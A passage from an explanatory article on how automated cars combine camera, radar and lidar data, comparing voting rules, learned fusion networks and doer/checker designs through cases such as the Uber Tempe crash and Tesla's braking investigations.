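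In the same data, 31.2% of objects were missed by both the camera detector and the lidar detector, compared with 21.3% if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.40 overall, and it rises from 0.16 within 10 metres to 0.51 beyond 50 metres. These values are far too high for the validation arguments based on independent sensors to hold, though two detectors that follow objects over many frames might do better.

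Sensors can also have different ranges by design. The car Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018 had a lidar with a range of over 100 metres. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, its radars reached 180 metres in a narrow beam and 65 metres in a wider one. If the lidar's limit was close to 100 metres, an AND rule would have rejected radar detections across up to 80 metres of road beyond the lidar's range. A car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) covers 80 metres in four seconds.

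Designers can avoid this by counting a sensor's vote only for places it can observe. The AND rule then requires both sensors to detect an object where their views overlap, while one sensor's detection is enough where only that sensor can see. This restores the detections but also lets through that sensor's false alarms, so the car's error rates vary across the scene.

The boundary between these areas also depends on the type of object and its direction from the car. Cao and colleagues found that the camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. The lidar's detection rate was 7 percentage points higher than the camera's for objects in front of the car and 20 points higher for those behind it. The gap is probably larger behind the car because the rear camera has a wider lens.

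### Waiting for more frames

Software can also combine detections from one sensor over time. An ***M*-of-*N* rule** accepts an object once the sensor has detected it in at least *M* of the last *N* frames. This is the *k*-out-of-*n* rule with frames in place of channels, so the same formulas apply.

Suppose a camera takes 10 frames per second, misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and reports a nonexistent one in 1%. If errors in different frames are independent, the rules compare as follows.

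| Frames needed | Misses | False alarms | Minimum delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (OR) | 0.001% | 4.9% | none | 0 m | 0 m |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.001% | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 6.7 m |
| 5 of 5 (AND) | 41% | 0.00000001% | 0.4 s | 5.6 m | 13.3 m |

The 3-of-5 rule reduces both kinds of error without a second sensor, but the car travels further before it reacts. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. If it starts braking 2.8 metres too late to stop in time, it hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

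In practice the reduction in errors is smaller, because errors persist from frame to frame. A poster still looks like a person in the next image, and a dirty lens stays dirty. Waiting for more frames mainly removes brief errors, such as a flickering radar ghost. A sensor of a different type can reject the poster immediately.

Buerkle and colleagues use several frames to check whether an object's motion is physically plausible. Their software predicts the object's next position from its reported speed and direction, then compares the prediction with the next measurement. They found that a longer interval usually makes a constant speed error easier to detect, so this check also works better if the car has time to wait.

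### The probability that an object exists

The software can keep an **existence probability** for each object and update it with every frame, instead of accepting or rejecting the object. As in the Chair-Varshney rule, it multiplies the odds of a danger by each report's likelihood ratio. The odds and ratios from the running example give these probabilities.

| Evidence | Existence probability |
|---|---|
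| None yet | 0.01% |
| Camera detects it once, radar does not | 0.1% |
| Camera detects it once, outside the radar's view | 1.9% |
| Both detect it once | 65% |
| Camera detects it in five frames, radar in none | 90.5% |

This approach handles unequal coverage well because a sensor that can't observe the place has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its failure to detect anything doesn't change the result. One sensor can also establish over time that an object exists, which the AND rule never allows. But the last row is too optimistic because it treats the five frames as independent. If the camera is pointed at a poster, four more frames add almost no information.

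If both sensors detect a pedestrian but the software fails to match the detections, it counts two objects, each detected by one sensor and missed by the other. Neither object's existence probability then rises above 0.1%, compared with 65% for a single matched object.

Buerkle and colleagues divide the ground around the car into cells, so they don't have to match one object with another. Every lidar point in a cell raises the probability that the cell is occupied. If the main perception system reports an object where no cell has a high enough probability, their monitor flags a false alarm. If a cell has a high probability but no reported object covers it, the monitor flags a miss. The method needs a safety margin around each object to allow for measurement noise, and this margin makes small position errors undetectable. The method also has difficulty with errors that make an object seem too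 close, but Buerkle and colleagues consider these less dangerous because they make the car more cautious.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 0.4 seconds later, so both sensors found her in time. The NTSB's reconstruction shows how the software interpreted the detections.

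| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown | alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
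| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them, it could not calculate that the woman was walking across the road. It treated her as stationary or, if a classification lasted long enough, predicted that she would follow the lane like a vehicle or a cyclist. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

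When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the danger and the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

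If the car had braked immediately at 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. But removing the delay would not have been enough to make the car brake that hard, because Uber had designed the system to brake hard only when this could prevent a collision completely.

The loss of tracking history mattered more than the delay. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and braking at just 2.7 m/s² from then on would have stopped it in time. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

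The crash had other causes besides the fusion software. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's.

Volvo later simulated how that system would have responded, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The system detected the pedestrian on a collision path only once she was 50 metres from the car, within both the radar's range and the camera's view. An AND rule causes this loss of range, but the simulated car still avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

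### Crashes that a different rule would have avoided

In Tempe, the software failed to connect successive detections of one person. Fusion software can also connect detections correctly and then rely on the wrong sensor. In *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) searched for such cases in Openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that combines a camera and a radar to follow the vehicle ahead.

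At low speed and close range, Openpilot used the radar. Otherwise, it first checked whether the camera detected a vehicle ahead with more than 50% confidence. If not, it ignored the radar and treated the road as clear. If so, it used the radar's measurements where they matched the camera's, and the camera's where they didn't. The camera could therefore overrule the radar, but not the reverse. This rule was neither AND nor OR, because both of those treat the two sensors alike.

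In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar measured 3.9 metres, but the camera estimated 11.8 metres with a confidence far below 50%, so the software reported nothing ahead and the car accelerated into the cyclist. An OR rule would have kept the radar's detection.

Zhong and colleagues built a search program, FusED, to find more of these crashes. It repeatedly altered simulated traffic scenes, favouring those in which the combined estimate was wrong while at least one sensor was nearly right. After each crash, it replayed the scene with a rule that always used the more accurate sensor. If the crash no longer happened, FusED attributed it to the fusion rule. It found more than 150 crashes caused by fusion across Openpilot's rule and a second method, which matches new detections with objects it is already tracking.

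The replacement rule can't work in a real car because it requires the true position of the vehicle ahead. The results therefore show that one sensor had the right information, but not that a practical rule would have used it. The count also doesn't measure how often such crashes happen on the road, since FusED searched for them.

Tian, Ding and colleagues, in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), added camera and lidar faults to Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that processes data from the two sensors separately before combining the results. They ran each simulated scene with and without the fault to identify the safety violations it caused. More than 60% of these violations also occurred when they repeated the tests with a real vehicle.

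### Networks that learn to combine sensors

Learned fusion combines sensor data without a hand-written rule for disagreements. BEVFusion, a widely used network, converts camera images and lidar points into separate grids of features that represent the scene from above. It then joins the grids and detects objects in the result, so it doesn't need to match camera detections with lidar detections.

The sensors' data still have to line up in space and time. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) measured how misalignment affects BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score, which combines detection accuracy with errors in properties such as position and speed. Severe spatial misalignment cut the score from 70.3 to 42.4, and severe timing errors cut it to 46.8.

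Researchers can tell which rule such a network resembles by removing one sensor. A network that behaves like OR should do about as well as the remaining sensor alone, while one that behaves like AND should detect almost nothing, whichever sensor is removed. Essl and colleagues tested three networks and reported their **mean average precision** (mAP), a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms.

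| Network | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

BEVFusion behaves as if it relies on lidar. It keeps 84% of its score without the camera but less than 2% without the lidar. Detection from the camera alone scored 35.6 in Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, so the camera images contain much more information than the second figure suggests. *Fusion4CA* (2026) criticises most networks of this type for relying too heavily on lidar and gaining little over lidar alone.

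Training can bring a network closer to OR. Essl and colleagues trained SB-BEVFusion on a mix of examples with both sensors, only the lidar, and only the camera. Narayanan and colleagues also removed sensors at random while training MambaFusion, to prepare it for losing one. UniBEV, also designed for missing sensors, does about as well without lidar as Kumar and colleagues' camera-only detector, but it scores lower than BEVFusion when both sensors work. The performance of SB-BEVFusion and UniBEV still drops more without the lidar than without the camera, which makes sense because lidar is better at locating objects in three dimensions.

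A damaged sensor can affect a network differently from a missing one. When Kumar and colleagues blurred parts of the camera images to imitate a dirty or fogged lens, BEVFusion's mAP fell only from 68.5 to 65.7. When they removed lidar points instead, its mAP fell to 50.1. A lidar-only detector's mAP fell to 34.1 under heavy loss of points, so the camera can compensate for a lot of missing lidar data when some remain.

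Bad data can make a network that combines sensors perform worse than a single good sensor. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) compares several detectors in simulated snow. FUTR3D, which combines camera and lidar, scored 64.2 in clear weather and 52.7 in snow, while CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, scored 59.3 and 55.9. The camera probably helped FUTR3D in clear weather, but in snow FUTR3D did worse than CenterPoint. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in networks that label every part of a scene. Neither AND nor OR describes this failure well, because both leave the good sensor's own detections unchanged.

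Short interruptions in sensor data are another problem. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, randomly removed the camera data from half of all frames and, independently, the lidar data from half, so both were missing in about a quarter of frames. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.7 to 27.7. A lidar-only detector that scores about 65 with complete data would still score roughly 32 if half its frames were empty, so BEVFusion did worse than it would have using lidar alone.

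Li and colleagues then added a module that predicts the missing data from up to six earlier frames. This raised mAP from 27.2 to 44.2 for CMT, another fusion network, under the same conditions, but BEVFusion gained only 3.7 points. The module helps during a brief gap in the data, but a pedestrian who first appears during the gap won't be in the earlier frames.

Some recent networks again choose explicitly which sensors to use. SARFusion has a camera branch, a lidar branch and a branch that uses both, and a router selects one for each possible object. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) uses a similar design.

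Without a router to select among the three branches, Zhao and colleagues' network scored 52.4 mAP, compared with 70.7 for a single fused branch and 71.1 with the complete router. In simulated fog, SARFusion scored 69.2, compared with 61.4 for the next best network. The router sends most objects to the camera branch when the lidar fails, and to the lidar branch when the camera fails. This is close to what an OR rule achieves after a sensor goes silent, but the router can also select the wrong sensor.

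Cao and colleagues make that choice easier to inspect. They used their detection data to map how reliable the camera and the lidar are at each distance and direction, adjusted for lidar point density. Adding this map to existing networks raised BEVFusion's mAP by 1.1 points but made no significant difference to GAFusion, which already adapts how it combines the sensors. An engineer can check the map before the car drives, although the network still learns how much weight to give it.

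## Decisions that are not a simple yes or no

Voting works for emergency braking because each channel has only two possible outputs. When a car has to decide where its lane runs or which path to take, three channels can produce three different outputs. If one places the lane to the left, another straight ahead and the third to the right, there is no majority. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz use lane position to illustrate this problem in their Mobileye presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*.

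A compromise between the channels' answers can be worse than one of those answers picked at random. Suppose a box is lying in the road and three channels each plan a safe way to deal with it.

| Plan | Speed on reaching the box | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 0 km/h, stops just short | 0 m |
| Channel B | 50 km/h | 2 m to the left |
| Channel C | 50 km/h | 2 m to the right |
| Average | 33 km/h | 0 m |
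| Median | 50 km/h | 0 m |

All three original plans avoid the box, but the average plan hits it at 33 km/h and the median plan hits it at full speed. The median works for an aircraft's angle of attack because there is only one true angle and good sensors give readings close to it, whereas a driving decision can have several good answers with a bad one between them.

### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme

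Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose three subsystems with different jobs. The **Primary** proposes an answer, such as the position of the lane. The **Guardian** checks whether that answer is valid, without producing one of its own. If the Guardian accepts the answer, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the **Fallback**, which computes its own answer. The car never mixes the two answers, so it cannot steer between a good path on the left and a good path on the right.

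If each subsystem is wrong with probability ε and their errors are independent, there are six cases. When the Guardian is wrong, it either rejects a good proposal or accepts a bad one.

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | accepts | not used | right | (1 − ε)² |
| right | rejects | right | right | ε(1 − ε)² |
| right | rejects | wrong | failure | ε²(1 − ε) |
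| wrong | rejects | right | right | ε(1 − ε)² |
| wrong | rejects | wrong | failure | ε²(1 − ε) |
| wrong | accepts | not used | failure | ε² |

The three failures add up to

2ε²(1 − ε) + ε² = 3ε² − 2ε³.

With ε = 1%, their probabilities are 0.0099%, 0.0099% and 0.01%, so the scheme fails in 0.0298% of cases, or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single subsystem.

A two-out-of-three vote has the same failure rate as the Primary-Guardian-Fallback arrangement, because both fail exactly when at least two of the three subsystems are wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, they are the same rule. In Mobileye's example, the Primary is a camera, the Guardian is a radar and the Fallback is a lidar. If the camera and the radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows that decision. If they disagree, the lidar decides, and its output must match one of the other two, which makes a majority.

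A strict Guardian is useful only with a good Fallback, because rejecting a good proposal causes a failure if the Fallback is wrong. Accepting a bad proposal always causes a failure, so the two kinds of error matter equally only if the Primary and the Fallback are equally good. Suppose the Primary is wrong 1% of the time and the Fallback, a cruder system, 10% of the time. Raising the Guardian's rate of wrong rejections by one percentage point then adds about 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, ten times as much as the same increase in its rate of wrong acceptances.

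### Shared blind spots and late handovers

The formula no longer holds if the Guardian has the same blind spots as the Primary. If both rely on cameras, for example, low sun could keep both from detecting a stopped lorry, so that the Guardian accepts a path that runs into it. Suppose each subsystem is still wrong 1% of the time when the others are right, but the Guardian accepts half of the Primary's bad proposals. The failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.51%. If the Guardian accepts all of them, the rate is 1.01%, slightly worse than the Primary alone, because the Guardian still sometimes rejects a good proposal when the Fallback is wrong.

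The Fallback can also fail because the car switches to it too late. If the Guardian rejects the Primary's path only 10 metres before an obstacle, a Fallback that immediately brakes at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h hits the obstacle at about 26 km/h. The Fallback's error rate on ordinary roads is a poor guide to its reliability in an emergency, since the car needs it mainly in situations that have already gone wrong. If it fails in 1% of ordinary situations but in 30% of those where the Primary has failed, the overall failure rate is 0.32%, about ten times the figure from the formula.

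Even with more fallbacks, the last one still has this problem. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a car whose new plan fails a safety check can fall back on its last planned trajectory, then on a prepared fail-safe trajectory, and finally on an emergency stop. The software checks each option before using it, except the emergency stop, because there is no other option if that fails the check.

The system that carries out the switch can also fail, but Mobileye's formula assumes that it never does. If it failed once in 10,000 decisions, it would add 0.01 percentage points to the 0.03% in the example above. If the subsystems were wrong only once in 100,000 decisions, the same switch would cause almost all the failures. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar design by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, which counts the decision system as a fourth subsystem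 alongside the primary, monitoring and fallback systems. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of backup planning, warns that handover and voting logic has its own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms typically neglects.

### BMW's vote on emergency braking

BMW's engineers kept the vote simple by limiting it to whether to brake now. Werling and colleagues explain the design with the example of an automated car in a traffic jam. The vehicle in front steers around another that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car suddenly has to react to the stopped vehicle. In their example, the car is allowed to fail in at most 1 in 2 million such encounters. Showing this for the system as a whole would take about 2 million successful trials, so they divide the task among three sensors.

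The radar, camera and lidar each have a separate channel, which works as follows:

1. It tracks the position and speed of objects.
2. It calculates the safe distance for the car's current speed, with margins for delays and for errors in perception and control.
3. It requests emergency braking if an object in the lane is closer than that distance.

A brake voter activates the brakes if at least two channels request braking. A separate **comfort channel** does the normal driving, and the vote takes effect only if that channel does not respond strongly enough. The safety argument therefore does not depend on the comfort channel, which can be designed for a smooth ride.

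Because the channels vote on braking, the software doesn't have to match their detections of individual objects, but two unrelated mistakes can form a majority. If the camera mistakes a poster for a car and the radar reports a ghost elsewhere in the lane, both request braking and the car makes an unnecessary emergency stop.

The channels usually detect an obstacle at different distances, so the number of votes required also determines when the car brakes. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h, brakes at 7 m/s² and takes half a second to react. Its safe distance is 28.2 metres if we ignore the other margins. The camera detects a stopped vehicle from 60 metres, the lidar from 25 and the radar from 12.

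| Votes needed | Distance at the deciding vote | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (OR) | 28.2 m | none, stops just in time |
| 2 of 3 | 25 m | 24 km/h |
| 3 of 3 (AND) | 12 m | 54 km/h |

Werling and colleagues record the distance at which each sensor detects an object, rather than a hit or a miss. A hit-or-miss score would count a late detection as a complete failure, even if it greatly reduced the speed of the collision. With three sensors, the vehicle brakes at the median of the three distances under a majority vote. A compromise is safe here because the distances lie on a single scale and braking earlier always reduces the impact speed.

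The stopped vehicle is also a difficult case for this vote. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar software sometimes has difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same one and outvote a camera that detected it. The channels also need the lane's position, which is not a yes-or-no value. For simplicity, the example assumes that the lane estimate has no error. In reality, an error in a shared estimate could cause all three channels to wrongly place the obstacle outside the lane, although BMW bases the estimate on both camera and map data to reduce this risk.

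In the worked example, the vote alone was not enough. A simulation gave about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours from this one situation, more than seven times the rate assumed for human drivers in all situations combined. Much of the delay came from filtering out brief detections, but the engineers kept the filter because removing it would have caused more false braking. Instead, they limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane. Slower driving gives every channel more time, so it helps even when the sensors share a weakness.

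Werling and colleagues warn that they simplified the architecture and that some of their numbers are unrealistic. In the production car, the comfort channel combines data from all the sensors and takes safety limits into account. Each sensor channel calculates its own safety limits, and if the car violates the limits set by two or more channels, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory. They note that this design strongly resembles Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The comfort channel acts as the Primary and the vote as the Guardian, but both use the same sensors, so dirt or heavy rain could affect both.

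### Doer/checker designs

In a **doer/checker** design, one system plans the driving and another blocks unsafe plans. This resembles Mobileye's scheme, but the backup is usually a simple manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) surveys several versions, which differ mainly in what the checker compares the plan with.

| The checker uses | It can detect | Main weakness |
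|---|---|---|
| the doer's own picture of the surroundings | planning mistakes | it misses every object the doer misses |
| a separate, simpler picture | planning mistakes and missed objects | a ghost in this picture triggers the backup |
| a separate picture, and compares it with the doer's | the same, and some problems before they become dangerous | harmless differences can stop the car |
| two separate pictures | more of the missed objects | a ghost in either picture restricts the car |

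Giving the checker its own sensors makes the doer and checker together act as an OR rule. The car brakes if the doer detects a pedestrian and plans to stop, or if the checker detects one and blocks the doer's plan. Replacing the simple backup with a Fallback that has its own sensors and can drive on when it finds the road clear turns the OR rule into a majority vote. For this decision, the main benefit of a capable Fallback is far fewer needless stops.

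Another version lets the doer plan only through space that both systems classify as free. This is an AND rule for "clear" and therefore still an OR rule for "danger". But the planner receives the ghost's location in advance, so it can slow down gently or steer around it. As a result, the car makes fewer emergency stops but drives more cautiously.

The checker is often simple so that engineers can verify it, but it still has to identify which obstacles matter. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a neural network drives the car while a verifiable lidar system detects obstacles and can override the network. The network may send lane positions to the lidar system to help it ignore obstacles that are not in the way. It must not influence obstacle detection, because that would invalidate the safety guarantee. Compared with an earlier design without this exchange, the car drives less cautiously when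 everything works, but the risk is marginally higher if all of the network's inputs fail together.

*Safetronic 2024*, a conference preview from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, reports that an industry working group found architectures combining a doer, a checker and a fallback most suitable for highly automated driving. The group valued this pattern because it makes a strict safety requirement easier to divide among subsystems, each developed to a less demanding standard. It named sufficient independence between the subsystems as a key challenge. BMW could not divide a requirement this way among its three sensor channels, because ISO 26262 allows it only if each channel can meet the original requirement alone, and none of them can.

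### The Safety Shell

Hanselaar and colleagues object that a simple backup manoeuvre is often unsafe in the situations that the main system cannot handle. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing creates a new danger. Their design, the Safety Shell, therefore uses two or more complete driving systems, each able to continue the journey, and keeps the emergency manoeuvre as a last resort.

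The software checks every system's planned path against every system's picture of the surroundings, so three systems require nine checks. For each moment of a path, it calculates the risk by multiplying the probability of a collision or other harmful event by the event's severity. It rejects a path if the risk is too high in any picture. This too is an OR rule on danger, but a ghost doesn't necessarily stop the car. The system that detects the ghost can plan a lane change around it, and the car can follow that plan.

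The Safety Shell ranks the systems by preference, based on their design and recent performance, and chooses among them by three rules:

1. Use the most preferred system whose path is safe, but don't switch too often for the sake of preference alone.
2. If the current path leads into danger, switch to a safe alternative that ranks high enough.
3. If the danger is immediate and there is no safe alternative, start the emergency manoeuvre.

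The preference score a system needs before the software will switch to it depends on the **last safe intervention time**, the time left before the emergency manoeuvre has to begin. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. If it needs 14 metres to brake, it can wait 1.9 seconds before braking. At first, the software switches only to a system with a high score, which gives the current system a chance to correct its plan. As the time runs out, the software accepts systems with lower scores.

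Uber's test car in Tempe also waited before braking, but for a fixed one second. When that second began, the car was about 23 metres from the woman and needed about 26 metres to stop. The last safe moment to brake had already passed, so a rule that waits only until that moment would have started braking immediately.

In numerical simulations, Hanselaar and colleagues found that the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives and interrupted automated driving less often. But it needs several different driving systems in one car, and it cannot calculate the last safe moment to respond to an object that none of them has detected. If they detect the object late, there may be no safe path left.

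### Excluding a channel that disagrees

The software can temporarily stop using a channel instead of outvoting it on each decision. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the object lists from several neural networks while the car drives. It compares only objects within a zone around the car, because including distant or irrelevant objects would cause constant alarms. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. If one network's list differs too much from the others in the type, distance or size of an object, the software leaves that network out when it combines the results.

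Another monitor looks for scenes unlike those in the training data, where all the networks might be wrong at once. If it finds one, the car is supposed to switch to a simpler method that groups lidar points and recognises vehicles and pedestrians by their shape. A majority vote does not protect against a mistake that all the channels share.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they put a box bearing a picture of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network detected some points but no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two networks, there was no majority to determine which one to exclude. Stopping was the right response because the box was a real obstacle, but the car would presumably have stopped for any disagreement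 of this size.

In the other test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The scene monitor flagged the scene as unfamiliar and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the network on the recorded scene, the monitor no longer flagged it. This shows that the network learned that scene, but it doesn't show how the network would handle other unfamiliar scenes. The researchers have not yet tested the automatic switch to the simpler method.

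With three or more networks, excluding the one that disagrees can repeat the mistake of the Airbus A321's computers, which rejected the only working sensor because the two frozen ones agreed. Exclusion can also do more harm than an ordinary vote. If the radar and the lidar both miss a stationary car, a majority vote overrules the camera on that one decision, but a monitor that excludes the camera also leaves later decisions to the radar and the lidar, with the same poor choice between AND and OR as after a sensor failure. A sensible monitor would therefore readmit a channel soon after it agrees with the others again, and slow the car down while the channel is excluded.

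## Automatic braking and the dispute over camera-only cars

**Automatic emergency braking** (AEB) warns the driver of an imminent crash, adds force if the driver brakes too gently, and applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. Nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States now have it, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Carmakers have therefore had to decide what happens when a radar and a camera disagree. They rarely publish how their systems combine the sensors, but one carmaker's rule became public after a fatal crash in 2016.

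### The 2016 Florida crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving along a Florida highway using its Autopilot driver-assistance system when a lorry turned left across its path. The afternoon was clear and dry, with the sun high behind the car. The car gave no warning and did not brake. It drove under the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h), and the collision sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver.

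The car had plenty of room to stop. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimated that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, during which the car travelled about 230 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 78 metres.

The closing report of the regulator's investigation, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), explains that Tesla's emergency braking "requires agreement from both sensor systems to initiate automatic braking". This is the AND rule, and it is tempting to blame it for the death. However, NHTSA's description of the two channels suggests that an OR rule would not have helped:

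- The camera used a Mobileye chip that classified vehicles by comparing them with a large set of images of their rear ends. The side of a trailer was not a valid target in that set.
- The radar system was meant for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, and the lorry was crossing.

If neither channel reports a danger, AND and OR give the same result. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote after the crash that the radar filters out anything resembling an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. This filter may therefore have removed the trailer from the radar's output before the system compared the two sensors.

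The car's records don't show whether one sensor detected something that the other did not confirm. The NTSB found no sign that the automation had identified the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but not in the last 95 seconds. These records describe the combined system rather than each sensor, and the camera images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event.

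Tesla's automatic braking was typical in not responding to crossing traffic. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers, and none said their systems up to model year 2016 were designed to brake for it. On a test track, a 2015 Tesla and a 2015 Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing or turning across its path.

An industry project had already explained why in 2011. It tested radar, camera and combined systems, and found that all three could prevent rear-end crashes or make them less severe. None responded reliably to crossing vehicles, whatever the settings, because the target was in view only briefly and the systems usually recognised it very late or not at all. The project also warned that braking for such crashes would be hard to balance against more false activations. When carmakers decided which objects each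 channel should recognise, they accepted these misses partly to avoid false alarms.

NHTSA closed the investigation without identifying a defect. It considered crossing traffic to be outside the system's expected capabilities and relied on the driver to watch the road. That reliance is harder to justify because the same report called a distraction of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable".

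### From two sensors to the radar alone, and then to cameras

Tesla told the investigators that it timed automatic braking to minimise the risk of preventing the driver's own evasive manoeuvre. If the driver seemed to be steering or braking to avoid the crash, the system did not intervene. Tesla blacked out its fusion logic in the public version of its answers, so that logic is known only from NHTSA's description.

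According to the answers, the driver saw a message and heard a chime if poor camera or radar visibility switched off the cruise control, but received no notification if a temporary fault, generally caused by the surroundings, cancelled emergency braking. Under an AND rule, a single blinded sensor is enough to disable braking, so this is when a driver most needs to be told.

In September 2016, four months after the crash, Tesla changed its software to rely more on radar and less on the camera. Tesla said the radar could now trigger braking without the camera's confirmation. This removes the extra misses caused by the AND rule, but lets the radar's false alarms trigger braking. Tesla gave the example of a discarded drinks can, whose concave base can appear on radar as a large obstacle.

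Tesla planned to limit these false alarms in two ways. If several cars safely passed a place where the radar detected an object, the software would add that object to a list of harmless ones. For other objects that only the radar detected, the car would brake mildly at first, then harder as the estimated probability of a collision rose.

Mild braking is a sensible response when only one of two sensors detects a hazard. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h could brake at 2 m/s² for one second while its sensors collect more data. This would slow the car by only 7 km/h if the alarm is false, but would shorten the emergency stop that follows from 55 metres to 47 if the hazard is real.

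Less than five years later, in May 2021, Tesla reversed direction and began building Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America without radar. It later stopped using the radars in older cars.

### Needless braking

Drivers soon began to complain about "phantom braking", in which the car slowed sharply on an open road. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022. Its documents give these counts for 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars.

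| Date | Complaints to NHTSA | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 | |
| 16 February 2022 | 314 or 354 | 416,000 |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 | |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 | 695,000 |

The two February figures come from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing report, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the notice that opened the case. The May figure comes from a letter in which NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for data.

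Complaints to a regulator are a poor measure of how often cars brake needlessly. Tesla had 25,731 reports, about 22 times as many as NHTSA. Together, without duplicates, they had 25,900, or about one report for every 27 cars. Publicity also affects the number of complaints, which NHTSA noticed rose around public events, including news coverage and the opening of its own investigation.

In the typical complaint, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and none of the cars came to a complete stop.

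NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard. The size of the slowdowns helps explain this. If the driver behind slows down in the same way a second and a half later, the gap shrinks by 7 to 13 metres, compared with 50 metres in the earlier example of a full emergency stop from 120 km/h. Needless slowdowns of this size are dangerous mainly when the following car is very close.

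These events involved Tesla's cruise control and its more advanced driver-assistance features. NHTSA treated them as separate from emergency braking, which remains active when those features are off. The events therefore don't show how often Tesla's emergency braking raises false alarms.

In October 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a software update could cause false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. The fault did not involve a second sensor. Two computer chips had lost communication with each other, which made the software miscalculate the speed of other vehicles.

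In February 2022, NHTSA also began investigating Honda's braking system, which combined a radar with a camera, for needless braking. By April 2024, the agency was examining about 3 million Hondas and had reports of 47 crashes and 93 injuries. Combining two types of sensor is therefore not enough to prevent false alarms. The comparison with Tesla's cruise control also suggests that how hard a car brakes without reason matters as much as how often.

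### What happened when the radar was removed

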